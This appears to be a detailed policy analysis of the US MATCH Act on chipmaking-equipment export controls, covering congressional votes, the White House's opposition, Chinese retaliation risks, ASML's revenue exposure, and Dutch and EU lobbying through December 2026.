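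The letter shows that conservative groups usually friendly to the administration also supported the bills. It adds no new evidence that the machines could be cut off effectively. In the House committee votes it cites, eight members opposed the MATCH Act, two opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and none opposed the Chip Security Act. This suggests that the MATCH Act was the hardest of the three to defend, which fits its unusual reach over foreign companies.

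Democrats made a more partisan case on 23 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit. Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" and said Trump "could take action today". Warren wanted Congress to set the rules by law so that they did not depend on talks between the administration and China. She and Schumer called for votes on measures attached to the defence bill, which Democrats had stopped the Senate from debating in July.

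### Objections from industry

According to Roll Call, groups representing major AI companies (except Anthropic) and their suppliers lobbied hard against the bills. They argued that the bills would stifle innovation and hand leadership in AI to competitors. Micron, however, supported the MATCH Act. On 3 September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of industry bodies that wrote to congressional leaders to object.

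Much of that letter concerned the Chip Security Act. The signatories feared that tracking devices would make foreign customers distrust American products. They objected that the MATCH Act would undermine diplomacy.

The act puts diplomacy at risk because it threatens allies with American jurisdiction while asking for their cooperation. But that objection would be stronger if the administration's diplomacy had produced results the act might undermine. The February letter had asked for an agreement with allies without a new law, and by September there was still no public sign of an agreement.

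### The White House position

In mid-July the administration had not taken a public position on any of the three bills. By 27 August, Chalfant was reporting that the White House opposed them, though it does not appear to have published its reasons. When Roll Call asked about Schumer's criticism in September, the White House spokesman Kush Desai blamed the Biden administration for letting technology "flow overseas" and called Trump's controls "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In the remarks Roll Call quoted, he did not say what was wrong with the MATCH Act.

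One possible reason, which would apply under any president, is that the act would write controls into law and take discretion away from the Commerce Department, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when the sponsors introduced it. The Trump administration has used that discretion to loosen some controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its older H200 chips to China.

The other likely reason the administration opposes the act is the trade truce with China. Nobody in the administration seems to have said so publicly, but its conduct fits that explanation. BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List after the truce began, and its plans for tougher limits on ASML's servicing reportedly stalled.

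The administration took no visible step of its own in these months to extend controls on chipmaking machines to all of China, and there was no sign of one in the prepared testimony of David Feith in June or Jeffrey Kessler in July. The White House therefore opposed the MATCH Act without offering Congress another way to close the same gaps.

### The affiliates rule and rare earths

The history of the "affiliates rule", which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, shows why the administration might fear Chinese retaliation. BIS issued the rule on 29 September 2025.

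On 9 October China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and precision machinery, including chipmaking machines. China dominates their processing. The rules would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Chinese officials would also have reviewed exports case by case if the buyer wanted the materials for chips at 14 nm or finer, or for the equipment to make them.

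This was China's version of the American de minimis rule, and it could have disrupted the supply of parts to toolmakers in several countries. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year. The American suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026, so the affiliates rule had no effect while Congress considered the MATCH Act that summer.

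China had other grievances in October 2025, including new American port fees, so the affiliates rule may not have been the only cause of its response. But an earlier case involved chipmaking equipment directly. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its foreign direct product rules for these machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and defence companies use all three.

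Retaliation against the MATCH Act is therefore a realistic risk, and it could hurt American manufacturers outside chipmaking. Chinese retaliation has raised the economic cost of American controls but has not always forced the United States to withdraw them. In the two earlier cases, the United States suspended the affiliates rule but kept its December 2024 equipment controls, and China later suspended its ban on the three metals anyway.

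The MATCH Act would make a compromise harder by limiting what the president could offer. In 2025 Trump could suspend the affiliates rule because BIS had created it by regulation. Under the act, BIS could not simply suspend the required controls on machines for a year in return for rare earths. Supporters want this limit, as Warren's remarks make clear, but the administration would lose a way to end a dispute before it did serious damage.

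The suspension of the affiliates rule also affects Baumgartner's June text, which keeps the condition that American controls must already have restricted SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and their affiliates on 1 January 2026. The rule was not in effect on that date. If the condition applies to each company separately, a subsidiary that only the affiliates rule would have restricted does not meet it. The text would still cover that subsidiary if it made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, but might not if it made older chips.

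### Beijing's response

China objected as soon as reports appeared that the Senate would add the three bills to the NDAA. Liu Chang, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic American bill but said China "firmly" rejected the addition of "negative content about China", according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Liu argued that markets and companies' choices had created global supply chains, and that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to them served nobody's interest.

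In an earlier statement quoted by Roll Call, the Chinese government warned that measures like these would "severely undermine" the international trade order and destabilise semiconductor supply chains. Neither statement, as quoted, threatened a particular countermeasure or mentioned rare earths.

China's appeal to market forces is hard to reconcile with its policy of telling fabs to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies. Its warning about supply chains is more credible, partly because China can cause some of the disruption itself. The Senate's delay brought the decision on the MATCH Act close to the end of the truce's first year. The elections were on 3 November, and the suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end six days later.

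## Dutch, European and Japanese opposition, and the position in December 2026

In April, American complaints about Dutch export rules came to focus on the NXT:1965i, an immersion machine that ASML reportedly planned to ship to China from the fourth quarter of 2026. John Moolenaar signed a letter to Rubio about the machine on 20 April, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the MATCH Act. He thought ASML was trying to get around the Dutch government's own security controls. The House Select Committee on China published the letter on 21 April.

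### The NXT:1965i

The 1965i is an older model that ASML had discontinued and was bringing back. It can print lines about as fine as ASML's other immersion machines, but Moolenaar himself described it as less capable than the 1980i. The important difference for export rules is overlay.

American rules sort immersion machines into bands by overlay, where a smaller figure is better. The most accurate models need a licence for any buyer in China. The 1970i and 1980i are in a second band with looser restrictions, and a machine whose overlay exceeds that band's upper limit falls outside both bands. Moolenaar explained that the parameters covered only machines already on the market, which the 1965i was not. The Dutch rules evidently left a similar gap.

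He asked Rubio to persuade the Dutch government to restrict the 1965i at least as tightly as the 1980i. If it refused, BIS could delete the upper limit and, if necessary, apply the foreign direct product rule to Dutch shipments. This was a much smaller demand than the MATCH Act's. ASML could still sell the 1980i to most Chinese fabs with a Dutch licence, so equal treatment would have blocked sales of the 1965i only to certain advanced fabs.

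Moolenaar's evidence for ASML's plan was thin, a January press report of an analyst's forecast. There is better evidence about the machine itself. ASML describes it on its product page as designed for volume production below 20 nm, which includes the 16/14 nm generation, where American rules begin to treat logic chips as advanced. Chinese fabs have also reportedly fitted better stages and sensors to the 1980i and might do the same to a 1965i.

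Moolenaar compared the machine to Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to fall just below an American limit. The comparison is only partly fair, since ASML was reviving an old design while Nvidia had made a new one to fit the rules. But in both cases a company could sell China something useful because a technical threshold did not cover it.

ASML and the Dutch government do not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and it is unclear whether ASML has shipped any of these machines to China. The House committee's version of the MATCH Act, which carries the same date as the letter, would require the agencies to ignore the overlay condition. The countrywide control would then very probably cover the 1965i along with every other ASML immersion machine.

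### How much ASML could lose

Reports differ on how much of ASML's business came from China in 2025. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* gives 33 percent of total sales. Manufacturing Dive, citing ASML's annual report, gives about 30 percent, and CSIS gives 27 percent.

The figures probably differ because the 33 percent covers only machines, while the lower figures also include servicing. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion. If a quarter of that came from servicing, the upper end of the range ChinaTalk gives for toolmakers, machines would have brought in about €24.5 billion, and 33 percent of that is €8.1 billion. Servicing in China, usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, adds roughly €1 billion. This brings China's share to 27 to 29 percent of all revenue, close to the two lower figures. Press reports that apply the 33 percent to the whole €32.7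 billion therefore probably overstate ASML's Chinese revenue by more than €1 billion.

China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. ASML expects it to be about 20 percent in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

Estimates of what the act would cost ASML vary even more, because they assume different bans. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), summarising a report in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk. The article gives neither the calculation nor the year. $9 billion is 20 percent of $45 billion (about €38.5 billion), a plausible 2026 revenue for ASML, so the figure may be ASML's entire expected business in China.

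That would make it an upper limit. Under the House committee's version, ASML could keep supplying existing Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China, and perhaps sell dry lithography machines to unlisted Chinese-owned fabs.

According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Fourteen percent of ASML's 2025 revenue is about €4.6 billion, more than three times the usual figure for servicing in China, so Dassen may have been describing a wider ban that would also reduce machine sales.

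In early December, the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expected Chinese demand for the older machines to dry up if the act took effect (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

| Estimate | Amount | Share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing in China | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | 3–4% of 2025 |
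| JP Morgan's forecast cut | Not stated | 10% of 2028 forecast |
| Loss attributed to Dassen | €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at 2025 revenue | 14–15% |
| All Chinese sales | Up to $9 billion | 24% of 2025 |

Although it is one bank's forecast, JP Morgan's figure is probably the best guide to the lasting effect, because it is for a year when the controls would be fully in force and ASML's other customers would have had time to expand.

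ASML might lose some of this business even without a ban. IO+ reports, without giving a source, that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If that is right, their orders would fall.

A Dutch member of parliament, Nicole Maes, called the act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy." That is hard to accept given the company's results. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML reported record sales of €11.7 billion, and its profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier, as demand for AI chips more than made up for China's smaller share. Still, losing a tenth of its revenue because of another country's law would seriously hurt ASML, the Netherlands' largest company.

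### German and Japanese companies

Two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the act would put a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Zeiss makes optics for both immersion and EUV machines, so it would lose orders if ASML sold fewer immersion machines. Trumpf probably has less at stake, because in chipmaking it is best known for the lasers in EUV machines, which ASML already cannot sell to China.

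Germany would probably count as an allied supplier country and would then have to adopt matching controls, which gives its government a more direct reason to object than the lost orders.

Tokyo Electron is the most exposed Japanese company. China provided 44 percent of its revenue in 2024, a larger share than ASML's, and the act would restrict its sales to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Nikon is less exposed because it has a tiny share of the immersion market. Canon makes no immersion machines, so its exposure depends on whether the agencies decide that its simpler machines are also chokepoints.

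The Japanese government has said much less than the Dutch. It declined to comment when the bill appeared in April and does not seem to have made a public statement comparable to the Dutch ones since then. Its silence does not show that it accepts the act, because a loud campaign in Washington would not fit the discreet approach that CSIS describes, and Japan could benefit from Dutch lobbying without taking part. But Congress has heard clearly from only one of the two most important allied governments about whether it would cooperate.

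### The case for leaving controls to allies

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States having the final say over Dutch export controls. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters in December. The EU maintains a common list of sensitive goods, but under EU law member states still license their export and enforce the controls. The MATCH Act would leave the Dutch government formally free to choose its rules, but an American agency would judge whether they were good enough and override them if not.

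Sjoerdsma added that Dutch companies "decide for themselves" which countries they export to, but that is plainly not Dutch policy. The government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China for years and requires licences for all the immersion models it has listed. He could defensibly argue that Dutch officials should be the ones to refuse exports, acting under Dutch law and answering to the Dutch parliament.

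A second argument is that the existing rules work. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the EU and its members have effective controls and that "there is no leakage." If he meant that exporters rarely ship controlled machines without a licence, he may well be right, but American complaints are mostly about lawful sales. Dutch rules allow sales of the 1980i and the 1965i to Chinese fabs, and even a country that enforced its rules perfectly could sell China a great deal of equipment that helps it make advanced chips.

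IO+ reports that the Dutch government prefers reviewing exports case by case to a blanket ban. Case-by-case review would spare a fab that makes only car chips, and it lets officials respond to new information. But it also requires them to know what each fab does now and will do later, which is the weakness identified in the February letter.

Allies can also point out that they would bear much of China's retaliation. CSIS gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes ordinary chips. The United States issued its affiliates rule in September 2025, and the resulting pressure was one of several reasons the Dutch government took back control of the company. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the shortage that followed shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

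China has since given itself more ways to respond. In April 2026 it issued regulations on supply-chain security that bring its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one framework. *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties under decrees adopted this year. If ASML had promised a Chinese fab ten years of maintenance and then stopped because of American law, it could be breaking Chinese rules. Matching Dutch controls might not protect it, since those would also be foreign restrictions to Beijing.

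Even a government sympathetic to the act might also object on practical grounds. CSIS writes that the Dutch and Japanese legislatures would both have to do substantial work for their countries to join a new arrangement for DUV machines. BIS has limited staff travel to the Wassenaar Arrangement, cut back its officials' contact with foreign governments, and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. An ally might therefore have 150 or 240 days to agree on highly technical controls with an agency that has few people left to discuss them.

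Finally, allies complain of a double standard. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling China older machines that might help it make AI chips when an American company may sell it the chips themselves. This is a good argument against the administration but a weaker one against Congress, where supporters of the MATCH Act also want to restrict Nvidia's sales.

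### How the sponsors answer

The sponsors say allies can keep control by acting first. An ally that adopted equivalent rules would issue its own licences, and its machines would not fall under American jurisdiction. Andy Kim, the leading Senate Democrat on the bill, presented the bill as a way to build a common position through diplomacy, according to Senate Democrats. Rich McCormick, a Republican supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, spoke of allies standing "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the United States.

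This answers only part of the sovereignty objection. An ally that adopts matching controls can decide individual licence applications, which matters because some could succeed even under a presumption of denial. But it can't decide whether immersion machines should need a licence for every Chinese buyer or what the normal outcome should be, and the Dutch government sees those questions as most of the policy.

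The sponsors' better reply is that voluntary coordination has had years to work, yet Dutch and Japanese controls still left gaps in 2025. The administration has shown no public progress since the February letter. China bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The newspaper also reported that the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. The most important Dutch control therefore came partly from the United States, and the Netherlands has accepted it since.

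But the EUV case also supports the other side. The United States persuaded the Dutch government without passing a law to compel it, and the resulting ban has lasted through changes of government in both countries. It is unclear whether persuasion could also secure a ban on immersion machines, which ASML already sells to China in large numbers. The Dutch preference for case-by-case review suggests that it could not, at least not a complete ban.

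Moolenaar appealed to ASML's own interest, telling *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and would eventually push ASML out of the market. ASML argues that a ban would hasten Chinese substitutes. Even if China does eventually push ASML out, the company has a reason to sell machines until then, so Moolenaar's argument is unlikely to persuade its shareholders.

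### Could the United States enforce the act against ASML?

American rules do not bind Dutch authorities, so if ASML had a valid Dutch licence to export a 1980i, they would not have to stop the shipment even if BIS had refused an American licence. Enforcement would depend on what the United States could do to ASML and its suppliers.

The United States can restrict ASML's sales to China most directly by controlling parts. If BIS barred Cymer's light sources from machines bound for China, ASML would have to say where each machine was going, and could lose access to all American parts if it gave a false answer. It could try to buy from Gigaphoton instead, but would have to adapt its machines, and Gigaphoton might face the same controls.

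ASML's American software and employees give BIS further leverage over the company, but neither would help BIS stop a Chinese engineer from repairing a machine with parts already in a local warehouse.

Fines and seizures are a credible threat because ASML has factories, staff and customers in the United States. The most severe penalty, in which BIS would cut ASML off from American technology completely, is much less credible. ASML might then be unable to build EUV machines for anyone, and American chipmakers need those machines as much as their Taiwanese and Korean competitors do. The administration would want the threat to change ASML's behaviour without having to carry it out in full.

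It would probably succeed, because ASML earns about four times as much outside China as inside it and would have little to gain from defying BIS. New machines would be the easiest to stop, since each one is large, expensive and traceable, while local servicing would be the hardest.

### What the EU could do in return

The EU has two laws that might apply. One is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws named in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the annex. If the Act were added, ASML would face a penalty in Europe for complying with it or in the United States for refusing. The EU added American sanctions on Iran to the annex in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them.

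The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to respond with tariffs or limits on procurement, investment and other trade when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy choice on a member state. The MATCH Act could fit this description because it would threaten Dutch exports to change Dutch law. But at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 percent of the EU's population, would have to agree that coercion had taken place. The six countries known to oppose the act have about 45 percent of the population.

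European leaders have not publicly threatened to use either law in this dispute, as far as reports of their meetings show. They have offered more coordination instead. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, on 23 June, while lobbying against the act in Washington (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia are also members. The Dutch government hoped joining would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

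There was little sign that it worked. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma as mainly irritated after speaking to his American counterpart on that visit, the second by Dutch ministers in a short time.

### November: the Dutch campaign reaches Brussels

In mid-November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", which began a more public phase of the campaign. The statement came at a bad time. According to Stanciuc, the bill had gained support in Washington after reports linked Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. The reports made members of Congress more eager to be seen acting on chips and China, although they had nothing to do with ASML.

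Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, Quell reported. The published texts would not bar all of ASML's business there, because they exempt foreign-owned fabs, though ASML might find a much smaller Chinese operation hard to sustain. Sjoerdsma also said the act was not certain to pass but that the government was preparing in case it did.

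He also said the Dutch first aimed to have the act taken out of the annual defence bill, because linking the two had made the act much more likely to become law soon, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). This was a sensible aim, since the Dutch had to persuade only the few negotiators who would write the final defence bill, rather than a majority of Congress. The White House also opposed the act and had the same interest in removing it.

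The next day, ten Dutch members of parliament submitted an amended motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions. The Commission came close to doing so three days later. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Šefčovič said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," and offered to deepen coordination with the United States "on an equal footing."

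Several ministers raised the subject with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. They had little need to persuade him, since the administration he belongs to already opposed the act. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, seemed to recognise that the decision lay with Congress when he said the Europeans would see what it decided.

### December: Sjoerdsma's trip and Gallego's doubts

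By 7 December Sjoerdsma had decided to go to Washington himself. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called the trip a last-minute effort. He was to leave a trade mission in the Gulf early and meet members of Congress and the administration on 9 and 10 December.

Sjoerdsma's aims had become slightly less clear. In November he had wanted the act out of the defence bill, and he and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had promised to do everything in their power to get it scrapped. Darroch reported that Sjoerdsma was now going to call for changes, although he still said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect." Changes may be a more realistic thing to ask of senators who support the act. The House committee's presumption of denial is closer to the Dutch preference than the original policy of denial, because it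 allows officials to consider each application. The two sides would still disagree widely about how many applications to approve.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, gave the Dutch their most encouraging news. He said the act was too broad and needed amending before it could pass, and that it might be left out of the defence bill and slip into 2027, IO+ reported on 8 December. IO+ does not specify which provisions he objected to. His complaint would make most sense if the Senate's unpublished version had kept the stricter terms of April, but that is a guess.

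Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. One senator's view does not determine what the negotiators will do, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just endorsed including the chip measures.

Negotiators do not appear to have published a final text of the defence bill by 8 December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed only the House bill, H.R. 8800, which does not appear to contain the MATCH Act. In 2025 the negotiators had published their text by 7 December. Darroch expected a vote later in the month, though that vote would be on the whole defence bill.

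### If the act has not passed by January

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. That includes both versions of the MATCH Act and, if the negotiators fail to finish, the defence bill. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the act, gather co-sponsors again and send it back through committee, despite the House committee's earlier vote of 36 to 8. They could reuse the text or start from a narrower one of the kind Gallego wants.

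Democrats take control of both chambers that month. This would not necessarily help the Netherlands, because Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, sponsored the act, and Elizabeth Warren campaigned to put it in the defence bill. In the House, Gregory Meeks would normally take over the Foreign Affairs Committee. He signed the February letter but has argued that Congress should hear from experts and leave technical details to BIS, so he might prefer a bill with fewer fixed lists and more discretion. A standalone bill would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so supporters might wait for the next defence bill.

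That would delay the act by about a year. If it became law on 31 December 2027, allies would have until 29 May 2028 to match American controls under a 150-day deadline, or until 27 August under a 240-day one. Until then, ASML could continue to sell China whatever Dutch rules allowed, including the 1965i if the Dutch government had not restricted it on its own.
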